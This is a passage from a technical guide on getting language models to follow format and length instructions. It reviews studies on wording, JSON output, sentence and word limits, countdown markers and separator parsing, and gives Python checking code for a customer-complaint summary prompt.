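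The number's position probably doesn't explain the 18-point drop. The number is the tenth word in the longer positive instruction and the twelfth in the one that lost 18 points, and a shift of two words seems too small to account for the additional 11.5-point loss. The two instructions also differ in that only the longer one keeps the phrase "exactly N words" intact.

The whole table follows that pattern. The three wordings that contain "exactly N words" lost at most 7 points. The four that contain "N words" without "exactly" lost 9 to 15, and the four in which "words" does not follow the number lost 18 or more. Zhan and colleagues did not set out to test this, and a pattern found afterwards in eleven wordings could be a coincidence. It still suggests keeping "exactly", the number and the unit together as an easy precaution.

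The wording also affected how far the models missed the target length. The average error was 0.71 words under the plain instruction and 2.96 under "Avoid using any number of words other than N". With "Use no word count except N", 9.3% of outputs had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% at baseline. For example, when the target was five words, DeepSeek Chat answered the planet question with "Jupiter", but it had written "Jupiter is the largest planet." under the plain instruction.

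These averages hide large differences between models. "Avoid using any number of words other than N" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 54.7% to 4.7%, but Claude Opus 4.8's only from 82.3% to 79.0%. In the nine-model control, Opus fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the positive sentence ended in the number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 60% with all three positive wordings. A wording that works for one model may therefore fail badly on another, even one from the same company.

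A test that uses a single wording can rank models in the wrong order for someone who uses a different one. When Zhan and colleagues switched from the plain instruction to "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs changed order, excluding ties. Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth, and Sonnet 4.6 took the lead with only 41.7% compliance. The researchers recommend reporting the average compliance across several wordings, the lowest compliance, and the gap between the best and worst wordings.

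The study tested only short English answers, with GPT-5.5's reasoning switched off, and companies have since released newer models. Even the plain instruction failed about half the time, so better wording can't make up for models' weakness at counting.

### Keywords, ranges and human readers

Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other rules on six of the models. One required a given keyword to appear exactly once, and the other allowed any length from 8 to 12 words.

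| Rule | Positive wording | Direct prohibition | Avoidance wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |

Most keyword failures were omissions. With a seventh model included, the share of outputs without the keyword rose from 22.8% under the positive wording to 58.9% under the avoidance wording, while repeated use remained rare. The models may have treated an instruction to avoid the wrong number of uses as an instruction to avoid the word. The effect varied widely across models. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by one percentage point and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose by three.

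The wider range was easier to comply with and reduced the effect of wording, so an author benefits from accepting a range where possible. The drop under the direct prohibition could be chance, but the avoidance wording had the lowest score for all six models.

An instruction can be clear to people and still work badly on models. To check whether the low-scoring instructions were simply unclear, five people read six of the word-count instructions at each of the four target lengths and judged whether each one required exactly that number of words. Every instruction received at least 90% agreement. All five readers took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require an exact count at every length, yet the models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the plain instruction. The group was small and did not judge the "do not" and "never" wordings. Still, the result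 shows that a prompt needs to be tested on a model even when a colleague finds it clear.

### JSON and the code fence

Zhan and colleagues' JSON test had the opposite result. The output had to be valid JSON with exactly the requested fields and no other text. Across six models, compliance was 13.1% with the positive wording, 16.1% with the direct prohibition and 20.6% with the avoidance wording.

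Nearly all the failures were outputs that the parser could not read, and almost none had the wrong fields. The paper's appendix shows two of the failures, in which the models wrote a complete and apparently valid object but put it inside a Markdown code fence. The fence is a line of three backticks before and after the text, which makes a chat window display the text as code. A strict JSON parser stops at the first backtick. Two examples don't show how many of the other failures had the same cause, but always adding a code fence would explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.0% under all three wordings.

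The advantage of the avoidance wording comes from one model.

| Wording | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-4.1 mini | Mistral Small | Both Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7.0% | 70.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prohibition | 28.7% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Avoidance | 55.0% | 62.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Without GPT-4o mini, the average would be 14.3% under the positive wording and 13.7% under the avoidance wording, so the test is weak evidence that avoidance wording suits JSON. It is better evidence that a model can produce the right structure and still fail because of the text it adds around that structure. If code fences are the main problem, removing them before parsing would fix many of these outputs under either wording.

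### Describing a format or supplying a template

A prompt writer can describe a format in a sentence or lay it out as a template with labelled slots. *StructuredRAG* (Shorten, Pierse and colleagues, August 2024) compared two prompts of roughly these kinds, using 112 questions about Wikipedia articles and six tasks that required JSON, from a single true-or-false value to a list of answers with confidence scores. The two models tested are now obsolete.

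The "f-String" prompt stated the task, gave the article and question, and then described the JSON format. The "Follow the Format" prompt set out a blank form with labels such as `task_instructions:`, `response_format:` and `response:`. It then repeated the form with everything filled in except the response, which the model had to supply.

| Model | f-String | Follow the Format |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 86.8% |
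| Llama 3 8B | 67.0% | 76.5% |

The two models appear to do better with different prompts only because of one of Llama's tasks. When Llama had to return a list of paraphrased questions, it failed every time with the f-String prompt and succeeded about 89% of the time with the form. On the other five tasks combined, it did better with the f-String prompt, succeeding about 80% versus 74% of the time. Shorten and colleagues report no significant overall difference between the two prompts.

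The prompts differed in content as well as layout. Only the f-String prompt mentioned JSON by name, and only that one ended with a warning, marked "IMPORTANT!!", against putting the JSON in a code fence. Gemini's perfect score may be due as much to that warning as to the style of the prompt. The form sometimes led models to add a "Reasoning:" line after the answer, as if there were another slot to fill. The most common failure overall was an opening remark such as "Sure, I can help you with that!"

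Shorten and colleagues then used OPRO, a procedure in which one model proposes new versions of a prompt and a program scores them, to revise the form for a task where Llama had complied only 25% of the time. Within ten attempts, OPRO found a version that produced compliant output every time on a small set of questions. The new version banned code fences, allowed only the listed fields and changed the last label to "response in pure JSON:". Any of these changes might account for the gain, but each adds a specific detail about the required output that the original form left out.

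### How many constraints, and in what order

The complaint prompt has only a few constraints, but a company's style guide can add a dozen. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,000 prompts, each with 1 to 20 constraints drawn from a pool of 21 and listed in shuffled order. The prompts asked for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos. Seven models wrote the responses in November 2025. Programs checked the rules on format, vocabulary and sentence structure, while GPT-4o mini judged vaguer ones such as clarity of purpose.

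A single overall score would hide how much compliance varied with the type of constraint. All seven models almost always kept their sentences short. When the prompt asked for a body organised into dashed lists, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 42% and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 7%. Some of these failures may come from other constraints in the same prompt. The pool of constraints also included a rule that the body should have two or three paragraphs, which is hard to reconcile with a body made only of list items.

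Purpura and colleagues scored responses leniently. They gave many partial credit and counted any score of 0.5 or more as a pass, so a list would pass if half its lines began with a dash. JSON with a minor error could also earn partial credit. This helps explain why all seven models scored 97% or more on the JSON constraint, while most models in WISE's strict test scored close to zero.

Nearly every model met a smaller share of its constraints once a prompt had more than 15 of them. Between 7 and 15, the share rose and fell without a clear trend, which suggests that the particular combination of constraints mattered more than the number. These figures are shares of constraints met, like IFEval's instruction-level score. The share of fully compliant outputs falls faster as constraints are added. If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all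 of 5 constraints 77% of the time and all of 15 constraints 46% of the time.

Some constraints also conflict with each other. For most of the models, responses that used the required keywords were less likely to reach the reading-ease target, probably because phrases such as "noise cancellation" lower a text's reading-ease score. Removing one of two conflicting constraints is likely to help more than rewording either.

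The results on order are harder to interpret. Purpura and colleagues found that the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more reliably, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better on later ones. But the score for each position is an average over every prompt long enough to have that position, so the score for the first position includes prompts with a single constraint, while the score for the twentieth comes only from prompts with twenty. Because longer lists reduce compliance at every position, early positions would score higher even if order had no effect.

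The advantage for early constraints may therefore be partly an artefact. The advantage for late constraints is more convincing because it appeared despite this bias. But Claude and Gemini did very well on the nineteenth constraint and much worse on the twentieth, so the last position is not always the best. A fairer test would compare positions only within lists of the same length.

### What the developers advise

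The three large American developers only partly agree in their published advice on format instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs".

WISE supports this advice only in part. The plain positive instruction did better than most of the negative ones, but a positive sentence with the number at the end did badly. WISE also compared instructions that all set the same target, whereas Anthropic's two examples don't. The ban on Markdown doesn't specify what the model should write instead, but the replacement does. The benefit may come more from this added information than from the positive phrasing.

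Anthropic's own sample instructions include prohibitions when there is something specific to prevent. To stop opening remarks, Anthropic suggests "Respond directly without preamble", followed by a list of phrases the response should not start with. The StructuredRAG prompts that named the code fence took the same approach and got good results, but neither case isolates the effect of the prohibition.

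Google's *Prompt design strategies* says that constraints can state what to do and what not to do. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that prohibitions that are too broad, such as "do not infer", can stop the model from doing simple arithmetic on the text it has. It recommends telling the model to reason only from the provided text instead.

Google gives more definite advice about order than the others. It warns that Gemini 3 may drop prohibitions, format rules and word counts that appear too early in a complex request, and recommends giving the source material first, then the task and finally these constraints. Purpura and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with this advice, but they concern an older model and the order of constraints within a list, not whether the list should come before or after the source material.

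OpenAI's advice focuses on the habits of particular models. *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists, tables and Markdown, so developers who need plain prose should ask for it. Its sample instructions include both requests and prohibitions. An instruction that corrected one model's habit can overcorrect the next model. *Using GPT-6.2* notes that the newer model writes more concisely by default and suggests reconsidering instructions like "be concise" when switching to it.

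According to the GPT-6.2 guide, OpenAI's programming interface places the contents of its top-level instructions field after the input, starting with GPT-6.2. Developers who put format rules in that field now get the order that Google recommends, but those who put them in a message at the start do not. The same prompt may therefore behave differently after an upgrade.

All three companies offer constrained decoding, but they differ on when to use it. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI advised developers to remove schemas from the prompt where possible and use its Structured Outputs feature. Google considers a prompt sufficient for simple JSON and recommends constrained decoding for complex schemas. Anthropic suggests trying a plain request first, saying its newer models can reliably match complex schemas, especially with retries. This advice is more optimistic than Anthropic's structured outputs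 page, which warns about relying on prompting alone. WISE's strict test included only two older Claude models, so its results don't show which page is right about the current ones.

When the answer must come from a fixed set of labels, Google suggests rewriting the question as a multiple-choice problem. In its example, a model was asked which of four categories *The Odyssey* belongs to, and it gave the category in bold and then an explanation. The multiple-choice version produced "The correct answer is mythology." This answer is shorter, but a program that expects only the word "mythology" would still reject it.

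Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule, for example that a text-to-speech program will read the output aloud and cannot pronounce an ellipsis. None of the three studies tested this. Giving the reason takes one clause, and it may help the model with cases the rule does not mention.

### Revising the complaint prompt

The original complaint prompt already asks for "exactly two sentences", which keeps the number and its unit together. The evidence supports leaving that phrase alone, although WISE tested words and not sentences. Two other parts are worth changing. The format rules come before the complaint, and "Write nothing else" does not name the additions that models actually make. A revised version might be:

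```text
Complaint: You charged my card twice for one kettle. The kettle
came on time and works well, but I want the second payment back.
```

Summarise the complaint above in exactly two sentences. After the
second sentence, write ### and then one category from this list:
Billing, Delivery, Product, Service.

A program will read your output. Begin with the first word of the
summary and end with the category. Do not add an introduction, an
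explanation or a code fence.
```

This version follows Google's order, gives a reason for the strictness, states where the output begins and ends, and lists three unwanted additions. It has well under fifteen constraints, and none conflict. The company should still test both versions on the same complaints with the model it intends to use, since some models in Purpura and colleagues' tests seemed to favour earlier constraints.

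The company could also test a template line such as `[sentence 1] [sentence 2] ### [category]` as a third version in the same comparison. The template would show that everything belongs on one line, which the description doesn't specify. But the model might copy the brackets into its output, and the results from StructuredRAG are too mixed to predict whether a given model would do better with the template.

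## Setting sentence and word limits

The revised complaint prompt still asks for exactly two sentences. Unlike the separator rule, which a model can satisfy by writing `###` once at the right point, a length limit applies to the whole output. The model has to fit all the content into two sentences, and it can't go back and shorten an earlier part. If the first two sentences deal only with the double charge, it must leave out the state of the kettle or write a third sentence.

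Word and sentence limits are harder to meet because the model generates tokens, not words or sentences. A long word may take several tokens, and a full stop may end a sentence or just an abbreviation.

### Counting while writing

Models do contain some information about length. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the length of a response from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers the model computes at each layer. At the first token of the response, the prediction failed in the early layers and became much better around the tenth. At the last token, it worked from the second layer on. The first-token result may show only that the activations carry forward the target length given in the prompt.

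Being able to count the words in a finished text also does little to help a model write to a required length. LARFT reports that training models only to count the words in a given text hardly changed their scores for following length limits. Qwen2.5-3B went from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7.

Models are often wrong about the length of their own output. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, asked models to add a word count to the end of each response. In the examples they present, models given a short limit wrote too much and reported too low a count, while models given a long limit wrote too little and reported too high a count. GLM-4-9B repeated the number in the instruction however much it had written. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write text that correctly stated its own word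 count. They succeeded 22% of the time when this was the only constraint.

A third counting test is less convincing. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, gave 11 models single sentences of one to ten words and asked how many "tokens" each contained, but scored the answers against the number of words. A model that counted tokens in the usual sense, including punctuation, would have been marked wrong. Accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words and below 20% for sentences of ten.

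Reasoning models can draft an answer, count its words and revise it before responding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in LIFEBench. The method helped somewhat at 16 words but failed at longer lengths.

### What counts as a sentence or a word

A checker needs a rule for where sentences end, and simple rules disagree. Here are two:

```python
import re

def count_marks(text):
    return len(re.findall(r"[.!?]", text))

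def count_pieces(text):
    return len(re.split(r"(?<=[.!?])\s+", text.strip()))
```

`count_marks` counts every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. `count_pieces` cuts the text wherever a space or line break follows one of those marks, then counts the pieces. They give different results for the compliant output from the kettle complaint:

```text
The customer paid twice for one kettle and wants the second payment
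back. The kettle arrived on time and works well. ### Billing
```

The output has two full stops, so `count_marks` returns 2 and the output passes. `count_pieces` returns 3 because it counts `### Billing` as a separate piece, so the same output fails. Splitting the output at `###` first and counting only the summary gives 2 under both rules.

Other cases remain difficult even after the label is gone. In this table, a slash stands for a line break.

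| Summary | `count_marks` | `count_pieces` | A human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer paid £49.50 twice. The kettle works. | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mr. Lee paid twice. The kettle works. | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1. The customer paid twice. / 2. The kettle works. | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| - Paid twice for one kettle / - Wants a refund | 0 | 1 | Two items, arguably no sentences |
| Summary / The customer paid twice. The kettle works. | 2 | 2 | 2, plus a heading |

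The last row is a false pass. Neither rule detects the heading, because it has no full stop and merges with the next sentence.

A library can handle some of these cases. The checkers in *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025) use the sentence splitter from NLTK, a Python library for processing text, which recognises many common abbreviations. But they first convert the text to lower case, which removes a useful clue, since a new sentence usually starts with a capital letter. Vasileva removes Markdown's bold, italic and heading marks before checking but leaves bullets in place. Vasileva also notes that these checks find zero sentences in a JSON object, so a company that moved the complaint task to JSON would have to count sentences within the `summary` field.

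Rules written for English may fail in other languages. Chinese, for example, ends a sentence with a small circle instead of a dot. When Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the IFEval compliance test to 30 languages in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, they had to adapt its checks to each language's punctuation.

Word counts also vary with the counting method. Vasileva counts anything between two spaces as one word, so "don't" and "state-of-the-art" are one word each. The code in *Self-Steering Language Models* uses NLTK's word splitter and then drops only punctuation, so "don't" counts as two words, "do" and "n't". The kettle summary has 21 words, but the whole output has 23 when split at spaces, because `###` and "Billing" each count as one. With a limit of 22 words, the output would pass only if the checker counted the summary alone.

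Vasileva's prompts include one sentence explaining how the checker will count, which removes the ambiguity. For the complaint, the prompt could state that the two-sentence limit applies to the text before `###`, and that the summary should not contain a list, a heading or abbreviations that end in a full stop. Then `count_pieces` would be accurate for nearly all compliant outputs. The company could send a human reader any output for which the two rules give different results.

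### Exact targets, maximums and minimums

LIFEBench is the broadest comparison of "equal to", "at most" and "at least" length limits. Its 360 tasks cover question answering, summarisation, reasoning and creative writing, half of them in English and half in Chinese. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues combined each task with all three limits at ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192, to make 10,800 prompts. The checker counts words in English and characters in Chinese.

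The score starts from the length deviation, $LD$, which is the difference between the actual and the target length divided by the target. For exact targets, the length score is

$$LS = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5\,LD} & \text{if } LD < 0, \\ 100\,e^{-2\,LD} & \text{if } LD \geq 0. \end{cases}$$

For a 100-word target, a 90-word answer scores 61 and a 110-word answer scores 82. The researchers penalise short answers more heavily because a user can delete extra text but can't easily supply what is missing.

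Of the 26 models, 23 averaged below 60 on exact targets. The three best appear at the top of this table.

| Model | Exact target | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Scores fell as the target length grew. o3-mini always scored above 80 for targets of 128 words or fewer, but no model consistently scored above 40 for targets of 4,096 words or more. When the target was 8,192 words, over 10% of responses on average stopped early, refused the task or avoided it in some other way. Nineteen models scored lowest on summarisation, which had the longest inputs.

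The length score does not measure how often a model complies with the limit. When Xie and Lee ran the exact-target prompts on GPT-4.1, it scored 62.9, but only 4.5% of its answers had exactly the right length. *Length Value Model* (2026) reuses the LIFEBench tasks but sets limits in each model's own tokens, so it warns that its results are not comparable with the original scores.

Models score high on maximums partly because maximums are easy to satisfy. An ordinary answer of 300 words meets a limit of 8,192 without any control over length, and so would a one-word answer. A maximum therefore suits a task where the only danger is too much text, while a task that also needs enough detail calls for a range. The WISE results on 8 to 12 words showed that models follow a range much more reliably than an exact number. *RECAST* (2025), a collection of prompts with many constraints, includes sentence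 limits of all these types, including "Respond in {} to {} sentences" and an approximate target with a tolerance of two sentences.

A length limit should use the same unit as the constraint it has to meet. If the complaint summary must fit a box on the screen, the company needs a character limit, since two long sentences can overflow the box and three short ones may fit. If a style guide requires two sentences, a character limit won't ensure that the summary has two.

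### Newer models and the few results on sentences

The models tested in LIFEBench date from 2025 or earlier. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on maximum lengths. It gave 20 models long packets of documents about fictional military crises and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words.

| Model | Mean words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over the limit |
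|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 2,247 to 3,576 | 10 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 2,503 to 3,517 | 17 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 of 30 |

Across all 20 models, 289 of 660 briefs were too long, and seven models never exceeded the limit. The strongest and newest models did not always comply best. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than the larger Opus 5, and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within the limit in all 50 of its briefs. More reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose mean length rose from 4,922 words at low effort to 5,453 at high effort. GPT-5.6 Luna's average is so close to 3,000 words that a different rule for counting words might change whether many of its briefs complied.

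GPT-6 Astra clearly responds to the limit, because it wrote 7,084 words on average without one. But staying 500 words or more below a maximum is easier than writing an exact number of words. MA-Bench didn't test exact targets, and WISE tested them only for answers of up to 12 words. It remains unclear how well current models meet exact targets of several thousand words.

Few studies report separate results for sentence limits. RECAST and *ConInstruct* (2025) both include such limits among many other constraints, and *ConInstruct* sets them for whole responses or single paragraphs. The clearest figures come from Vasileva, who tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models wrote exactly the required number of sentences 100% of the time when that was the only constraint, but exact word counts of 40 to 60 were among the hardest constraints in the test. Sentences are probably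 easier to count because a text of that length has only a handful of them, and punctuation marks the end of each one.

Models met sentence counts less reliably when prompts added other rules, averaging 54% across prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. Many of these constraints, such as making the first letters of the sentences spell a word, are stranger than anything in the complaint prompt. Most models were also limited to 4,096 tokens per response, which may have cut off some that reasoned at length. With a strong model, the company would probably see a rate closer to the single-constraint result, but it should still measure the rate with the separator and the label included.

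### Countdown markers

If a task needs an exact number of words, the prompt can make the model write the count into its output. The method of Xie and Lee, published in August 2025, works as follows for a target of $N$ words:

1. The model writes the marker `<N>`, with the actual number in place of N, and then one word with any punctuation attached.
2. It lowers the number by one, writes the next marker and adds the next word.
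3. After the word that follows `<1>`, it writes `<0>` and stops.
4. A program removes the markers.

The prompt also contains a correct example and three typical mistakes, such as stopping before `<1>`. A six-word sentence would look like this before the last step:

```text
<6>The <5>customer <4>wants <3>the <2>payment <1>back. <0>
```

The model no longer has to keep a running total. It reads the last number and subtracts one, and the number also shows how many words are left to finish the sentence. Xie and Lee mark every word because with sparser markers, such as one every fifth word, the model would have to count the words in between.

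The share of outputs with exactly the right length rose from 1.9% to 94.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 0.7% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V3 on passages of 1 to 1,000 words with no set topic. GPT-4.1-mini reached only 38.9%. For o4-mini, the share rose from 41.6% to 51.2%, but the average error also grew, from 4% to 48% of the target length, because the model sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers.

Gains were smaller on harder tasks, and the paper's figures conflict. The abstract reports over 95% compliance for GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied questions, with no loss of quality. In the results table, compliance rises from 9.7% with a plain instruction to 74.9%, while quality, as rated by o4-mini, falls from 4.84 to 4.06. The table is more believable, since the paper's discussion of the trade-off uses the same figures. On LIFEBench, where targets go up to 8,192 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact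 length 39.1% of the time.

Asking for a draft without markers first, and then a version with markers in the same response, recovered the lost quality. GPT-4.1 scored 5.33 this way and hit the target length 66.9% of the time. Writing word by word under a countdown probably leaves little room to plan, and a draft settles the content first.

A 1,000-word passage carries 1,001 markers, each of which adds tokens that the user pays for and waits for. The text is hard to read until a program removes the markers, and any draft must be removed too. The method makes sense for a product description that must have exactly 50 words, but it would be excessive for the complaint summary. There, the company could number the two sentences instead and remove the numbers afterwards, though Xie and Lee didn't test the method on sentences.

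### Training models to follow length limits

Developers can also train a model to control length. According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, earlier work added length limits to two existing sets of prompts, found that models often exceeded the limits and used training to improve compliance. One of the resulting sets, MT-Bench-LI, comes from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025). Its limits are realistic for the task because they are the lengths of answers that three other models gave to the same questions.

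The LARFT method combines two kinds of training. The model earns a reward that falls in proportion to its distance from the target length, and it also practises counting the words in its own earlier outputs. The counting practice matters most at the start and fades out as training goes on. Zhang, Du and colleagues report LIFEBench scores for targets below 4,000 words:

| Model | Before | Reward only | Reward and counting |
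|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Counting practice alone had little effect, but it clearly added to the effect of the reward. Training on example answers of the right length made all four models worse, perhaps because such examples never show the model an answer of the wrong length.

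Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell 8 points after length training, from 82.5 to 74.5, although the researchers describe the loss of general ability as negligible and report a largest drop of 2.02 points. A company that trains its own small model for length should therefore retest it on the actual task. For everyone else, the main implication is that length control depends on how the developer trained the model, which may help explain why models of similar strength differ so much in MA-Bench.

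### What a shorter answer leaves out

A length limit can lower content quality even when the model complies, usually because the model leaves something out. MA-Bench scores omissions and mistakes separately. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for its ten scenarios. Most describe what a good brief should contain, and 157 describe a specific mistake, such as presenting an uncertain report as fact. A brief misses out on credit for each omission and receives a penalty for each mistake.

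Under the 3,000-word limit, even the best model got only 62% of the items right. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures on required content by keywords in the grader's explanations. About 60% were plain omissions, 8% were incomplete treatments, under 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, and 28% were left unclassified. Omissions were bound to dominate this count because it covers only the items that test whether something is present. The other items show that mistakes were also common, at three to five per brief.

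The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes, 3.1 per brief, but came fifth on the overall score. The four models above it usually exceeded the 3,000-word limit, and the researchers cut their briefs to that length before grading. Astra left more than 600 words unused, which may have reduced its coverage, although the study doesn't isolate the effect. Scores were much more closely correlated with length when there was no limit, with a rank correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.26 under the limit.

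The limit doesn't explain every omission. One brief by Claude Opus 5 made three citations to the paragraph that listed the partner governments but named none of them. Another brief by the same model, on the same scenario and under the same limit, named all seven.

The company can check its summaries in the same way, with one list of facts that a summary must contain and another of mistakes it must not make. For the kettle complaint, the required facts are the double charge, the request for the second payment back and the fact that the kettle works. One likely mistake is to say that the customer wants to return the kettle. Consider two summaries:

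```text
The customer paid twice for one kettle. The kettle arrived on time
and works well.
```

```text
The customer paid twice for one kettle and wants to return it. The
kettle arrived on time and works well.
```

Both summaries have exactly two sentences, and both leave out the request for the second payment. The second also invents a return. If many summaries resemble the first, the company could allow a third sentence or tell the model to state what the customer wants. Allowing more sentences would not correct the invented return. Fixing that would take a better instruction or a better model.

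## Choosing separators, tags and list formats

The company can check the two sentences and the category only after its parser has split the output at `###`. The split works only if the model writes the separator exactly once and in exactly the expected form.

### How splitting fails

The model may omit the separator, as in the kettle output that ended "works well. Billing". It may also write the separator twice, for example by adding the heading `### Summary` above the first sentence. This is more likely with `###`, because three hash marks at the start of a line make a heading in Markdown. The separator can also appear in the text being summarized. If a customer complains about "order ###4471", a good summary may repeat the order number with its hash marks.

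The `###` separator can also change because Markdown uses hash marks for headings. A model that treats the category as a heading may pick a different level and write `## Billing` or `#### Billing`. It may also put a backslash before each hash mark so that the mark displays as ordinary text. The program should read the raw output, because a chat window that displays `### Billing` as a heading removes the hash marks.

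The function below reports which of these failures occurred. It takes both the complaint and the output so it can check whether an extra separator might have come from the customer.

```python
import re

LABELS = {"Billing", "Delivery", "Product", "Service"}
SEP = re.compile(r"(?<!#)###(?!#)")    # exactly three hash marks

def parse(complaint, output):
    parts = [part.strip() for part in SEP.split(output)]
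    if len(parts) == 1:
        altered = re.search(r"##|\\#", output)
        return None, "separator altered" if altered else "separator missing"
    if len(parts) > 2:
        copied = SEP.search(complaint)
        return None, "separator in content" if copied else "separator repeated"
    summary, label = parts
    if not summary:
        return None, "summary missing"
    if label not in LABELS:
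        return None, "label not in list"
    return (summary, label), "ok"
```

| Output (shortened) | Result |
|---|---|
| `... works well. ### Billing` | ok |
| `... works well. Billing` | separator missing |
| `### Summary ... works well. ### Billing` | separator repeated |
| `... order ###4471 ... works well. ### Billing` | separator in content |
| `... works well. #### Billing` | separator altered |
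| `... works well. ### **Billing**` | label not in list |

The function can report the wrong cause when two failures coincide. If the model copies "order ###4471" and then omits the real separator, the function finds one `###`, splits there and reports that the label is not in the list. The closed label set still exposes the error. If the second part were free text, such as a draft reply to the customer, the function would split in the wrong place and report success.

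The remedy depends on the type of failure. If the separator often comes from the content, a rarer string would help, and the company can search its past complaints for a candidate before adopting it. Many repeated or altered separators suggest that the model is treating `###` as Markdown. A string with no meaning in Markdown, such as `@@@`, would avoid that.

### Seven ways to wrap an answer

Wrapping marks both ends of the answer, whereas a separator marks only one boundary. Do and colleagues compared seven kinds of wrapping on five sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They tested four models, all now obsolete: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo (which they call ChatGPT). Estimated quality in this table is EstTrueE, the accuracy of only the compliant outputs, averaged over models and tests.

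| Wrapping | Compliance | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| `<ANSWER>` and `</ANSWER>` | 75.1% | 33.8 |
| A sentence to fill in: "So the answer is: [placeholder]" | 72.5% | 37.2 |
| Double square brackets | 60.9% | 33.5 |
| Double parentheses | 60.7% | 28.6 |
| Single asterisks (italics) | 59.6% | 30.2 |
| Double asterisks (bold) | 57.1% | 31.7 |
| Triple quotation marks | 18.6% | 24.6 |

ChatGPT complied about 95% of the time with the tags and with the sentence to fill in, but only 46% of the time with triple quotation marks. Gemma complied with triple quotation marks 1.4% of the time.

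The tags and the fill-in sentence may have done better than the other formats because of how their instructions were worded. Only those two instructions printed the exact string the model had to produce. The other five described the marks in words, and "triple quotation marks" could mean single or double ones. The comparison therefore can't show whether tags themselves work better or models just do better when they can copy the string. Either way, a prompt should print its separator exactly.

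The quality column partly measures compliance, because the formula for EstTrueE gives zero when no output complies. The average then includes that zero as if every answer had been wrong. Llama's score of 18.9 for triple quotation marks covers ten tests, and in six of them no output complied. Its average on the other four was 37.0.

Identical opening and closing marks also make the checker harder to write. The procedure that Do and colleagues print adds the counts of opening and closing marks and requires a total of two. A correct bold answer has two double asterisks, each of which counts as both an opening and a closing mark, so the total is four and the procedure, read literally, would reject it. ChatGPT complied with the bold format 93% of the time, so the actual code must have handled this case differently. Tags avoid the problem because the closing tag has a slash.

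### Lists and mappings

Do and colleagues tested four list formats on two tasks: marking each document in a list as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to a topic, and extracting key phrases from a scientific text.

| List format | Compliance, all models | Estimated quality, all models | Compliance, ChatGPT | Estimated quality, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item per line | 68.3% | 27.3 | 88.3% | 39.0 |
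| Bullet points | 50.1% | 16.9 | 84.6% | 33.7 |
| Python list | 43.8% | 27.9 | 71.0% | 35.8 |
| `[SEP]` between items | 40.6% | 14.8 | 89.2% | 40.5 |

`[SEP]` has a lower average than bullet points in Do and colleagues' table, although they write that bullet points gave the lowest performance. The low average comes mainly from Mistral and Llama, which scored 3.4 and 0.0. For ChatGPT, however, `[SEP]` had the highest compliance and the highest estimated quality.

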